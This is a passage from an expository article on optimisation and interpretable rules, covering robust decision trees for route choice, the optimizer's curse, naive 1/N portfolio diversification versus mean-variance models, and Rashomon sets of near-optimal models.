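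Another tree also has a total cost of 36 on correct readings but is harder to mislead. Goerigk and colleagues describe a version in which the worst misreading raises the cost of street 2 in case 2. A tree that fits this description chooses path A only if the readings are at most 5 for street 1 and at most 6.5 for street 2. To mislead the driver in case 5, the adversary would have to lower the reading for street 1 by 5 and for street 2 by 1.5, which exceeds the budget. The adversary can still raise the reading for street 2 in case 2 from 5 to just above 6.5, which increases the driver's cost from 6 to 13. The total cost is then 43 based on the paper's table of costs, although the paper gives 41.

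The protection costs nothing here when the readings are correct, although the driver has to learn a second question.

### The formulation and the two budgets

Let cⱼ be the true costs in training scenario j, ξⱼ the errors in the user's readings, and T(cⱼ + ξⱼ) the solution that tree T prescribes for those readings. The best hedged tree solves

min over T of max over (ξ₁, …, ξ_N) of Σⱼ cⱼ · T(cⱼ + ξⱼ).

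The errors appear only inside the brackets because they affect which leaf the user reaches but not the cost of the solution there. The maximum runs over all misreadings that a budget allows. A *global budget* limits the sum of all errors across the N scenarios, as in the example. A *local budget* limits the sum of errors within each scenario, so the adversary can interfere with every scenario at once.

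With a local budget of 5, the adversary can mislead a driver who uses the ordinary tree in cases 2, 4 and 5, for a total of 64. The other tree's total stays at 43. A driver who ignores the data and always takes path A has a total of 57, so a tree that is perfect on correct readings can be worse than no tree.

Goerigk and colleagues proved that a large enough local budget lets the adversary send every scenario to every leaf, so the best rule is a single fixed solution. The budget is large enough once it exceeds the number of questions on a path through the tree multiplied by the widest range of any single cost in the training data. In the example, a budget above 20 guarantees this for trees with two levels of questions.

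### How to build a hedged tree

The exact method alternates between two steps. It first builds the tree with the lowest worst-case total over a short list of misreadings, which initially contains only the correct readings. It then finds the worst misreading for that tree by calculating the smallest error that would lead the user to each leaf in each scenario. With a local budget, the adversary picks the worst leaf within reach in each scenario. With a global budget, it must also choose which scenarios to misread. If the resulting total is higher than the one from the first step, the method adds this misreading to the list and builds a new tree. It stops when the two totals agree.

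The method soon becomes too slow. On grids of 4 × 4 nodes with five training scenarios, it solved all 20 instances within an hour when inputs were assumed to be read correctly. At the error level used in the main experiments, it solved eight with a local budget and none with a global one.

A simpler search did best overall when the tree had to guard against misreadings. It draws the tree's questions at random, finds the best solutions for the leaves, and repeats this until time runs out. With a local budget, it scores each scenario by the worst leaf that a misreading could lead to. Each leaf's solution therefore has to suit the scenarios that belong there and be tolerable for those that might arrive by mistake. Drawing the solutions at random and searching for the best questions usually did noticeably worse.

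### Results on grids

The main experiments used grids of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 nodes, which have 6 to 252 routes. Each scenario came from one of three types of traffic. Goerigk and colleagues trained on 3 to 10 scenarios, tested on 1,000 and averaged every result over 20 instances. They set the local budget to 5 per cent of the level at which a fixed route is certain to be best. For a tree with two levels of questions, that is a tenth of the widest cost range of any edge. The global budget was the local budget multiplied by the number of training scenarios.

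The table shows the percentage by which each rule cost more (+) or less (−) than an ordinary tree. The ranges cover all grid sizes and numbers of training scenarios.

| Rule | Training, correct readings | Test, correct readings | Training, worst misreading | Test, worst misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree hedged with local budget | 0 to +0.24 | −1.5 to −3.7 | −8.3 to −15.4 | −3.6 to −8.3 |
| Tree hedged with global budget | +0.8 to +2.0 | +0.4 to −3.1 | −12.3 to −16.0 | −0.8 to −4.3 |
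| Fixed route, local budget | +6.7 to +9.0 | +2.3 to +7.3 | −2.3 to −7.8 | −0.3 to −4.7 |
| Fixed route, global budget | +6.7 to +9.0 | +2.3 to +7.3 | −10.2 to −13.0 | +1.6 to +5.9 |

Misread inputs hurt the hedged trees less than they hurt the ordinary ones in every setting. The advantage was smaller on test scenarios than in training, especially with a global budget. Goerigk and colleagues used the same absolute global budget in testing as in training, so the adversary had to spread it over 1,000 scenarios instead of at most ten.

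More surprisingly, the second column shows that trees hedged with a local budget had lower costs on new scenarios than trees designed for correct readings, even when users read every cost correctly. The saving ranged from 1.5 per cent on the smallest grid to 3.7 per cent on the largest. On the largest grid, hedging almost doubled the tree's advantage over a fixed route, which cost only 3.8 per cent more than the unhedged tree.

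Simplicity alone did not produce the gain, because the fixed route, the simplest possible rule, cost 2.3 to 7.3 per cent more than the ordinary trees when the test scenarios were read correctly.

All these figures come from small, artificial grids and a single error level. They do not show how far any rule was from the optimum.

### Why hedging can help when nobody misreads anything

Goerigk and colleagues report the gain on new scenarios but do not test its cause. A plausible explanation is that a new case often resembles an old one with slightly different figures. Suppose the next morning in the two-path example resembles case 5, except that street 1 really costs 5. The ordinary tree sends the driver down path A, which costs 13, although path B costs 4. The hedged tree sends the driver down path B because street 2 still has a high cost. A search that guards against misreadings tends to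 place thresholds well away from the training scenarios, which also leaves room for ordinary variation.

The training scenarios alone give little reason to prefer a hedged tree. With three training scenarios on the 4 × 4 grid, trees hedged with a local budget had the same training cost as ordinary trees, but their cost on test scenarios was 2.2 per cent lower. Several trees presumably tied for the lowest training cost, and the ordinary search had no basis for choosing the one with the safest thresholds.

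Part of the hedged trees' gain may come from the search method rather than from protection against misreadings. An exact search produced the ordinary trees, while a random one produced the hedged trees, and in earlier experiments by Goerigk and Hartisch, trees from a less thorough search sometimes did slightly better on new scenarios. The obvious check is to run the random search with a budget of zero and compare its trees on the test scenarios, but Goerigk and colleagues did not report one.

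More training data would also help settle the matter. If hedging works by preventing overfitting, its advantage should shrink once there are enough scenarios to place the thresholds accurately. The advantage had not begun to shrink on the 4 × 4 grid, where the saving was 3.3 per cent with ten training scenarios, but ten is still very few.

A third check is to compare hedged trees with ordinary trees that already have some protection against overfitting. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, made this comparison for trees that predict a category. They focused on survey data, where rewording a question may change people's answers but not the category to predict. They trained the ordinary trees with a penalty for each question in the tree, and tuned that penalty on data held back from training.

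On 12 public datasets with artificially altered answers, the hedged trees were generally more accurate than the ordinary ones, by up to 12.5 per cent in the worst case and 4.9 per cent on average. However, the budgets that worked best on altered data reduced accuracy on unaltered test data by 5 to 10 percentage points on average. This makes it doubtful that hedging would still bring a gain without a loss on the grids if the ordinary trees also had a tuned penalty. It remains possible, because the tasks differ and the budgets are not comparable.

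Justin and colleagues also found that hedging made their trees smaller. The median tree had four questions with small budgets, two or three with the budgets that worked best, and none with the largest. Each extra question gives an adversary another chance to mislead the user, so the search drops questions whose benefit doesn't outweigh that risk. But hedging added a question in the two-path example, so it doesn't always make a rule simpler.

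### Related work since 2024

No direct successor to the hedged route trees seems to have appeared by late 2026. The sparse budget formulas that Goerigk and colleagues published in August 2026 and their district lists both rely on inputs being read correctly. The lists let a driver avoid a closed street, but a driver in the wrong leaf can't tell from them that it is the wrong one.

Other researchers have guarded against different errors. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) applies the worst-case approach to contaminated data in systems that make predictions and then optimise. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, assume that the readings are correct but the tree may be wrong. Several trees can fit past data almost equally well and still group today with different past days. Their method looks for a decision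 that keeps the expected cost below a target for every tree whose fit is within some margin of the best, and makes that margin as large as possible.

They tested it on the demand for chicken at a restaurant in Stuttgart, which is real data, unlike the grids. For 8 June 2015, the best-fitting tree recommended an order of 32, while the hedged order was about 36. Over 153 test days, hedging reduced the average cost of the worst tenth of days by 8.3 per cent and the number of days on which the restaurant ran out by a quarter. The average cost over all days fell by only 1.2 per cent, which could be chance, so the clear benefit was on bad days. The method calculates a separate order for each day and uses several trees to explain it, so the staff do not have one tree to follow.

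### The missing comparison with a solver

Goerigk and colleagues compared hedged trees with ordinary trees and fixed routes in their grid experiments, but not with a solver that receives the same misread costs. The results therefore cannot show whether people who follow a tree are better protected against bad data than people who rely on a black box.

The solver is safer in the two-path example. Errors that add up to 5 can change the apparent difference between the two paths by at most 5, and the paths differ by at least 7 wherever the choice matters. So the solver's total stays at 36, while the trees' totals rise to 50 and 43. For route problems in general, errors that add up to Γ can make a solver's route at most Γ worse than the best one. A tree has no such guarantee. With the ordinary tree, an error of 5 adds 14 to the driver's total.

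This advantage depends on limiting the sum of the errors. A solver needs all four costs, while the driver with the ordinary tree reads only one. If each reading may be off by 5, the adversary can make the solver choose the more expensive path whenever there is one, for a total cost of 79. Both trees then cost 64, and always taking path A still costs 57. Goerigk and colleagues suggest future work to estimate the possible misreadings from past data, which could change which of these rules is safest.

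## Restrictions that help when the objective is estimated

A solver may work with the wrong costs because inputs were misread, but more often it does so because nobody knows the true costs when the decision is due and the organisation has to estimate them from past data. The proof that a restriction cannot improve the result then no longer applies, and a more restrictive rule can do better.

### Why the winner disappoints

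Suppose a planner estimates the value of several options, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Optimizer's curse*, reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the planner overestimates the chosen option by that much on average. The average overestimate rises to 1.54 with ten such options and 2.51 with 100. It is smaller when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but this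 finding still held.

The planner is disappointed but loses nothing, because all three options are worth the same. But a loss can arise when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a factory knows that its current supplier saves it 5 a month. Ten new suppliers would each save it 4, but the factory can only estimate these savings, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is about 5.5. The factory switches in 82 per cent of cases and saves 4.18 on average, whereas it would save 5 if its manager refused to consider new suppliers.

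Smith and Winkler propose instead using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before comparing them. In practice this usually means *shrinkage*, moving each estimate towards a value that seemed plausible before the data came in. If the manager knows that new suppliers typically save about 4 and moves every estimate halfway towards 4, the factory switches in only 21 per cent of cases and saves 4.79 on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both that paper and Smith and Winkler's use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data help determine how far to shrink. Shrinkage leaves all eleven suppliers as candidates and does not give the manager a simple rule.

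### Approximation error and estimation error

A rule learned from data can fall short for two reasons. The class of permitted rules may not contain the best one, which causes *approximation error*. The data may also lead the search to the wrong member of the class, which causes *estimation error*. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, use this distinction to study when requiring interpretability makes classifiers less accurate. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone has marked some of the available classifiers as interpretable, without looking at the training data, and that the search must choose among those.

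Restricting solutions to a simpler class can never reduce approximation error, for the same reason that it cannot improve the result when the objective is fully known. But it can reduce estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit noise in the data. Suppose an unrestricted class has no approximation error and an estimation error of 8, while a simple class has an approximation error of 3 and an estimation error of 2. The simple class then has the lower total error, 5 compared with 8. If estimation error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the totals are equal with twice as much data, and the unrestricted class has the lower total with more than that.

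| Training data | Free class | Simple class |
|---|---|---|
| **Original amount** | 0 + 8 = 8 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| **Twice as much** | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| **Ten times as much** | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 |

The simple class performs better at first, equally well when the amount of data doubles, and worse with any more data than that. If estimation error fell only in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, as it does in many standard guarantees, the two classes would tie at four times the original amount.

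With plentiful data, only approximation error matters, so requiring interpretability reduces accuracy if the simple class lacks a good rule and barely reduces it if the class contains one. With scarce data, the simple class may be less accurate, equally accurate or more accurate, depending on how much its estimation error falls compared with how much its approximation error rises. Dziugaite and colleagues use this to reconcile studies that report a trade-off with studies in which the interpretable model did better.

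How much data is enough depends on how flexible the class is. A common measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. A four-leaf tree can reproduce any yes-or-no labels on four cases that differ in one numerical feature, so a perfect fit to four such cases is no evidence that the tree will work on a fifth. Dziugaite and colleagues quote a guarantee that the gap between training and test error is at most on the order of √(V/m), where V is the VC dimension and m is the number of training cases. A simple class never has a higher V than the free class that contains it.

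Restricting the class lowers an upper limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. Even the limit may not fall if the free class contains an almost perfect rule, because the free class's limit can then shrink like V/m rather than √(V/m), where V measures the complexity of the class and m is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, a free class with V = 100 then has a limit of about 0.01, while a simple class with V = 10 that lacks such a rule has a limit of about 0.03. The simple class may then be worse on both kinds of error.

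Requiring a simple rule can also make the search harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "approve if A and B, or C and D, or E and F". Finding a good rule of this form is computationally intractable in general, even when a perfect one exists. Rewriting the rule as a long list of conditions that must all hold makes the search feasible, but learning the list takes more data, and with 20 yes-or-no features it may draw on 64,000 possible conditions. An organisation that insists on the short form may therefore end up with a worse rule, even if the best rule could be written in that form.

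### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly in investment. In the *mean-variance model*, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor wants a high average return and a low variance. Let μ list the expected returns of N assets above the interest on a safe deposit, let Σ hold their variances and covariances, and let γ measure the investor's dislike of risk. The investor chooses the holdings x that maximise x·μ − (γ/2) x·Σx, and the solution is x = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ. With 25 assets, the solution requires estimates of 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. The *1/N rule* needs no estimates because it puts an equal share of the money into each asset.

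DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the 1/N rule with 14 models on seven datasets of monthly returns. The models included the plain mean-variance portfolio, Bayesian versions that shrink the estimates, portfolios that ignore expected returns, and portfolios without *short positions* (negative holdings created by selling borrowed assets). For the main results, they estimated each model from the previous 120 months, recorded its return in the following month, then moved the window forward. None of the models was consistently better than 1/N.

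An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives the following monthly *Sharpe ratios*, which divide the average return above the safe rate by its standard deviation.

| Dataset | Mean-variance, fitted to all months | Mean-variance, on new months | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US size and value portfolios plus four factors | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

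DeMiguel and colleagues treat the first column as the result without estimation error. It is probably too high, because the weights are fitted to chance variation in the same months used to calculate the ratio, which is the optimiser's curse again. The fall from the first column to the second therefore overstates what an investor would gain from perfect knowledge of μ and Σ. The comparison between the second and third columns doesn't have this problem.

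The draft uses an example of two assets to explain the poor results. Both return 8 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.99, so the investor should split the money equally. But if the estimate for the first asset is 9 per cent, the model's portfolio has 635 per cent of the money in that asset and minus 535 per cent in the other. Because the assets move almost in step, even a small difference in estimated return looks like a nearly safe profit. The next table shows the true annual Sharpe ratio of this portfolio and two simpler ones, first if the estimate is wrong and then if it is right.

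| Portfolio | Estimate wrong | Estimate right |
|---|---|---|
| **635% and −535%** | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| **100% and 0%, the best without short positions** | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| **50% and 50%** | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Both restrictions protect the investor from a wrong estimate and waste some of the value of a correct one.

### How much data the free portfolio needs

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out when the 1/N rule should win. If the investor knows Σ and estimates only μ, from M months of normally distributed returns, the equal split has the lower expected loss when

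S*² − S₁/ₙ² < N/M,

where S* is the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and S₁/ₙ that of the equal split. The left side is the approximation error of the 1/N rule and the right side the estimation error of the free portfolio, both up to the same constant. Suppose the two monthly ratios are 0.15 and 0.12. The difference of their squares is 0.0081, so with 25 assets the free portfolio needs about 3,100 months of data, and with 50 assets about 6,200.

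For values based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues report similar requirements of about 3,000 and 6,000 months of data, or 250 and 500 years, while investors typically use five or ten years. Yuan and Zhou write in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* that such a requirement raises a serious question about whether anyone can reliably apply the theory.

The number of months required depends heavily on how much better the best portfolio is. If its monthly ratio were 0.30 instead of 0.15, 25 assets would need only about 330 months. The 1/N rule also looks better than it would on single stocks, because most of the assets in these datasets are diversified portfolios. DeMiguel and colleagues say they use the rule as a benchmark and do not recommend it as a strategy.

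### Why a wrong constraint can help

Many funds forbid short positions. Green and Hollifield argued in 1992 that this should hurt, because a single factor that drives most stocks, such as the overall market, can make large negative holdings optimal even for an investor who knows every variance and covariance. In practice, the ban often helps, and Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explain how it can reduce risk even when the true optimum includes short positions.

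They consider an investor who wants only the lowest variance. Their main proposition is that the best portfolio under the ban is also the best portfolio without a ban for an altered set of variances and covariances. A later note by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang restates this proposition and corrects the proof of a different result in the paper. Suppose the estimated variances of two assets are 4 and 1, and their covariance is 1.5. Without a ban, the investor holds −25 per cent of the first asset and 125 per cent of the second. With a ban, the holdings are 0 and 100 per cent, which an unrestricted investor would choose if the first variance were 3 and the covariance 1.

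The ban therefore acts like a correction that lowers the estimated covariances of the assets the investor would otherwise sell short. Those estimates are often too high by chance. In this example, the ban raises the variance from 0.875 to 1 if the original estimates are right, but lowers it from 1.125 to 1 if the altered ones are.

The tests by DeMiguel and colleagues support this account. The models with the best Sharpe ratios either ignored expected returns and limited short positions, or mixed the equal split with a portfolio that ignores expected returns. Bayesian shrinkage of the expected returns did little by itself. In its most common version, the data determine how far the estimates move towards a common value, and the estimates moved only 31 to 66 per cent of the way. DeMiguel and colleagues conclude that these portfolios still relied too much on the estimated returns.

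### The defence of optimisation

In *In Defense of Optimization*, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) blame the inputs, arguing that a short rolling window often produces implausible expected returns. They report that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights when the expectations come from longer samples or other simple assumptions. Kritzman and colleagues repeated the argument in 2025, saying that the studies they criticised had naively extrapolated from five years of returns. The main results of DeMiguel and colleagues used ten years, although their five-year results were similar. Kritzman and Turkington also have an interest in the outcome, because Kritzman helped to found State Street Associates, part of a large financial company, and Turkington runs it.

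Their argument is nevertheless compatible with the case analysis of Dziugaite and colleagues. Better expectations reduce estimation error, so leaving the portfolio unrestricted can do less harm. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, likewise found that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from the mean-variance model, and benefit more when they consider more assets. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) instead considers an investor who must estimate everything from past returns. In theory, a larger choice of assets can only help this investor, but each added asset also brings more parameters to estimate, which can worsen results on new data.

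Another objection is that DeMiguel and colleagues compared 1/N with weak alternatives. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *Simple Active Portfolio Strategies that Outperform Naive Diversification*, attribute the success of 1/N largely to a research design that focuses on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme trading. They found that mean-variance optimisation often beats 1/N before trading costs, which can wipe out the advantage.

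The complaint about extreme trading has merit. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023 and trading costs of half a per cent. On the industry data, the plain mean-variance strategy traded 154 times the investor's wealth in an average month, while the equal split traded about 2 per cent of it. Nobody would run such a mean-variance fund, so beating it is weak evidence for the equal split.

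Gelmini and Uberti still found no strategy that beat 1/N on every dataset and measure. But the optimised portfolios did better than in the original study, with 19 statistically significant wins on the Sharpe ratio instead of 5. The number of wins also rose as the estimates used more data.

| Data used for each estimate | Significant wins over 1/N, out of 72 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Previous 60 months | 8 |
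| Previous 120 months | 19 |
| All months so far, at least 120 | 24 |

These counts use a 10 per cent significance level, so chance alone would produce about seven wins if every strategy were exactly as good as 1/N. Sixty months of data therefore gave the optimised portfolios hardly any detectable advantage. The number of wins rose with more data, as the split into two errors predicts. Gelmini and Uberti suggest that higher volatility in recent decades explains why there were more wins than in the original study, but they did not test this separately.

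Using more past data helped the plain mean-variance portfolio on one dataset but not on the other. On the industry data, which covered 41 years, its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.06 with 120 months of data to 0.39 with all past months, well above the equal split's 0.22. On the US sector data, which covered only 21 years, it fell from 0.14 to 0.12, below the equal split's 0.22.

### Less-is-more heuristics

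The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the 1/N rule a standard example of how people can do better by ignoring information. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* discusses an anecdote Gigerenzer likes to tell, that Markowitz used equal shares for his own retirement savings.

Gigerenzer and colleagues have better evidence from a rule called *take-the-best*. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person using it checks the most reliable cue, such as whether each is a capital, and looks at the next cue only if the first does not distinguish the cities. In tests on 20 small datasets in the 1990s, multiple regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was slightly more accurate on new ones.

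Critics reply that ordinary regression is a weak baseline when data are scarce. The psychologists Parpart, Jones and Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best and similar heuristics are equivalent to regression with an infinitely strong prior belief. Gradually weakening this belief turns the heuristic into ordinary regression, and in all their simulations some intermediate version predicted best. These results suggest that the heuristics beat ordinary regression because the prior restricts the estimates, but that giving some information less weight works better than ignoring it. The intermediate versions are harder to apply in one's head.

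### Whether readability contributes anything

All these gains come from limiting how much the data can influence the answer, and a restriction can do that without making the answer interpretable. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that many of their conclusions hold for any subset of classifiers, so the same case analysis would apply if someone labelled a random subset "interpretable". A list of ten complete production plans, each 50 pages long, is a very small class with little room for estimation error, but no worker could follow any of the plans.

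The ban on short positions is a similar case. Investors can read the resulting portfolio, but they cannot calculate the weights themselves or see why the weights changed since last month. According to Jagannathan and Ma, portfolios under the ban do about as well with plain covariance estimates as with estimates that already include shrinkage. The ban can therefore largely replace shrinkage, which is also unreadable in this sense. The 1/N rule is readable and needs no data, but the same is true of putting everything into the alphabetically first asset, which would usually be a bad idea.

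A readable form also does not always keep estimation error low. For example, the budget formulas with 24 coefficients overfitted, even though each is only a weighted sum. Similarly, the gain from hedged trees on correctly read inputs may come more from restricting the search than from the trees being easy to follow.

Readability could still help in its own right if it lets experts choose a better class. A factory manager can say in advance that the maintenance budget should rise with the disruption rate, and a designer can build this into a formula. Few people could express the same knowledge as a condition on the millions of weights in a neural network. The restricted class would then have a low approximation error because someone understood it. Dziugaite and colleagues leave open the case where experts instead look at the fitted rules and discard those that seem absurd. The guarantees then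 no longer apply as they stand, because the permitted class depends on the training data.

The experiments on route trees and budget formulas cannot settle the matter, because no rule could beat a solver that knew the true data of every test scenario. A fair test would give every method the same past cases and the same incomplete information about new ones, and compare four methods:

- a solver that uses plain estimates
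- a solver that uses shrunken estimates, with the amount of shrinkage tuned on past cases held back from training
- a readable rule, such as a small tree with familiar questions
- a rule of the same form and size, whose questions use arbitrary mixtures of the inputs that nobody can interpret.

A computer would carry out all four exactly, so differences between users could not affect the result. No published experiment on interpretable surrogates appears to include all four.

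If the readable rule beat the plain solver but only matched the other two methods, restriction alone would explain its success. The organisation could still prefer it, because staff could follow the rule and its solutions would be no worse. If the readable rule also beat the uninterpretable rule of the same size, the familiar features would have to reflect useful knowledge about the problem. Repeating the test with more past cases would show whether this advantage lasts or disappears as the data grow, as the simple class's lead did in the worked example.

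## Many near-optimal solutions and the chance that one is simple

A simple rule may also come close to the best one because there are so many good rules. If thousands of different rules are within a per cent or two of the optimum, some of them may be simple, whether data are scarce or plentiful. The idea comes from a dispute in statistics about prediction, and only part of it applies to optimisation.

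### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In a 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics, Leo Breiman wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the *Occam dilemma*. He also described the *Rashomon effect*, which is that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named it after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Breiman used the effect to criticise colleagues who fitted one simple model and read it as a description of nature, since another model could fit just as well and support a different explanation.

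Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the second observation undermines the first, because if a dataset has many good models, some of them are likely to be interpretable. In Rudin's view, Breiman saw a conflict because he compared extremes. His simple models were linear formulas and trees from CART, his greedy 1984 method, which can miss the best tree. A linear formula that includes age must treat a prisoner's risk of reoffending as changing at a constant rate with age, although the risk falls and then levels off. An additive model, which adds up one curve per input, can represent this pattern and still fit on a sheet of paper.

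Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, was one of the essay's first commentators and disagreed with Breiman. He reported that a large scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses newer data from the same company, which released it for a competition on explaining black boxes. The task is to predict from 23 features whether a borrower will default.

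| Model | Test accuracy | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The accuracies vary by about two percentage points between test sets, so the order of the last four rows means little. A single tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, also reached about 72 per cent. The models differ much more in what they rely on. Scrambling an external risk estimate raises the loss of the boosted trees by 18 per cent and that of the additive model by only 1 per cent.

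On these data, even logistic regression, which is simple in Breiman's narrow sense, performs about as well as the black boxes. One credit dataset cannot show how common this is. Rudin and colleagues say that very similar results hold for many other datasets, but their group develops interpretable methods and so has a stake in the answer.

### When good models have simple neighbours

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the intuition into a theorem. They start from a large class of complex models. If L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data and f* is the model with the lowest loss, the *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class with

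L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ,

where θ is a small tolerance. The theorem needs three conditions:

- The simple models are spread well among the complex ones, so that every good complex model has a simple one within some distance δ.
- The loss is smooth. Two models that are δ apart differ in loss by at most a constant times δ.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of models, where a ball is everything within δ of its centre.

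Each ball then contains at least one simple model. If several balls fit into the Rashomon set without overlapping, there are at least as many good simple models as balls.

Suppose a lender's best model is a smooth curve on which the risk of default rises from 0 to 1 as debt increases. A decision tree with ten leaves can approximate this curve with a staircase of ten equal steps. The staircase is never more than 0.05 away from the curve, so its average absolute error is at most 0.05 higher. With a tolerance of 0.05, the tree therefore belongs to the Rashomon set.

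The first condition is much harder to meet with more inputs. Semenova and colleagues list a standard result for approximations made of steps on a fixed grid. With d inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes 2ᵈ times as many steps, or 1,024 times as many for ten inputs. A class of trees big enough to approximate every curve in ten dimensions would no longer be simple. Real problems may need far fewer steps than this guarantee suggests, but nobody can tell from the theorem alone.

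The theorem also does not give a way to find the simple models. Finding the best small tree or short list of rules can be NP-hard. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest first running several standard methods, which takes little computation. If methods of very different complexity score about the same, the Rashomon set may be large, and the harder search for a simple model is more likely to be worthwhile.

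They tested this on 38 public datasets with five methods, from logistic regression to random forests. They measured the size of the Rashomon set by the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of all models in the class that are good, which they estimated by sampling trees of depth seven. Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods performed within about five percentage points of one another, and none overfitted badly. The methods also performed similarly on some datasets where the ratio was small.

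Five points is a generous tolerance, since many lenders would pay for a model that classified five more applicants in a hundred correctly. The ratios in the experiments are also far smaller than in the paper's idealised case, where 1 per cent of 100,000 models are good and 526 models drawn at random are enough for one of its guarantees to hold with 99 per cent probability. Even those that count as large are around 10⁻³⁷ per cent. A random draw would almost never find a good model at that ratio, so the argument depends on the simple models lying close to the good ones. The experiments are consistent with that but do not test it directly.

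### How noise produces many good models

A later paper asks why so many datasets have large Rashomon ratios in the first place. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace them to outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine, such as whether someone will commit a crime within two years of leaving prison. Their path has four steps:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and noise then flips 20 per cent of the outcomes at random. The model is now wrong in 26 per cent of cases, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
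2. Training results become a worse guide to new cases. The main term in the paper's bound on this gap grows with the standard deviation of the loss, so in this example it rises by almost half.
3. An analyst who checks the model on data held back from training notices the gap and switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a CART tree fell.
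4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best one, because each extra level of a tree adds bad models faster than good ones. The researchers confirmed this on 19 datasets.

The second and third steps again describe estimation error. In the fourth, "good" means close to the best model of the simpler class, so the ratio can be high even if every model in that class is poor. Only the analyst's check in step 3 shows that the simple class can compete with the complex one.

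Noise also enlarges the Rashomon set when the analyst keeps the same model class. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25 per cent of the outcomes in 12 datasets and found that the number of good trees of depth four rose on average. Arithmetic explains at least part of this rise. If each outcome flips with probability ρ, an error rate of e becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, so the difference between any two models' error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.25, a model that was 8 percentage points worse than the best becomes 4 points worse, which puts it inside a tolerance of 5 points.

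The simple model has not improved. How much its new standing matters depends on where the noise comes from. If the flipped outcomes are typing errors, the complex model is still 8 points better at predicting the truth, but the bad records hide this. If chance decides a quarter of the outcomes, there is no hidden truth for the complex model to predict better, and using the simple one loses only 4 points. The researchers expect real datasets to contain both kinds of noise. They also acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

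### Where complex models keep their lead

Rudin accepts that the argument weakens when there is little noise. A photograph of a chair has only one right label, so a more complex model can keep getting more accurate. Very large neural networks dominate image recognition and language for this reason. If a complicated function generates the outcomes without any noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny, which is also why a simple copy of a finished black box usually loses accuracy. But simple models can still match complex ones when noise is low. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection because they are easy to tell apart.

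In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with most of the connection weights forced to zero. They then looked for the *circuit* behind each of several simple skills, such as closing quoted text with the right quotation mark. A circuit is the part of the network that is enough to perform the skill. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

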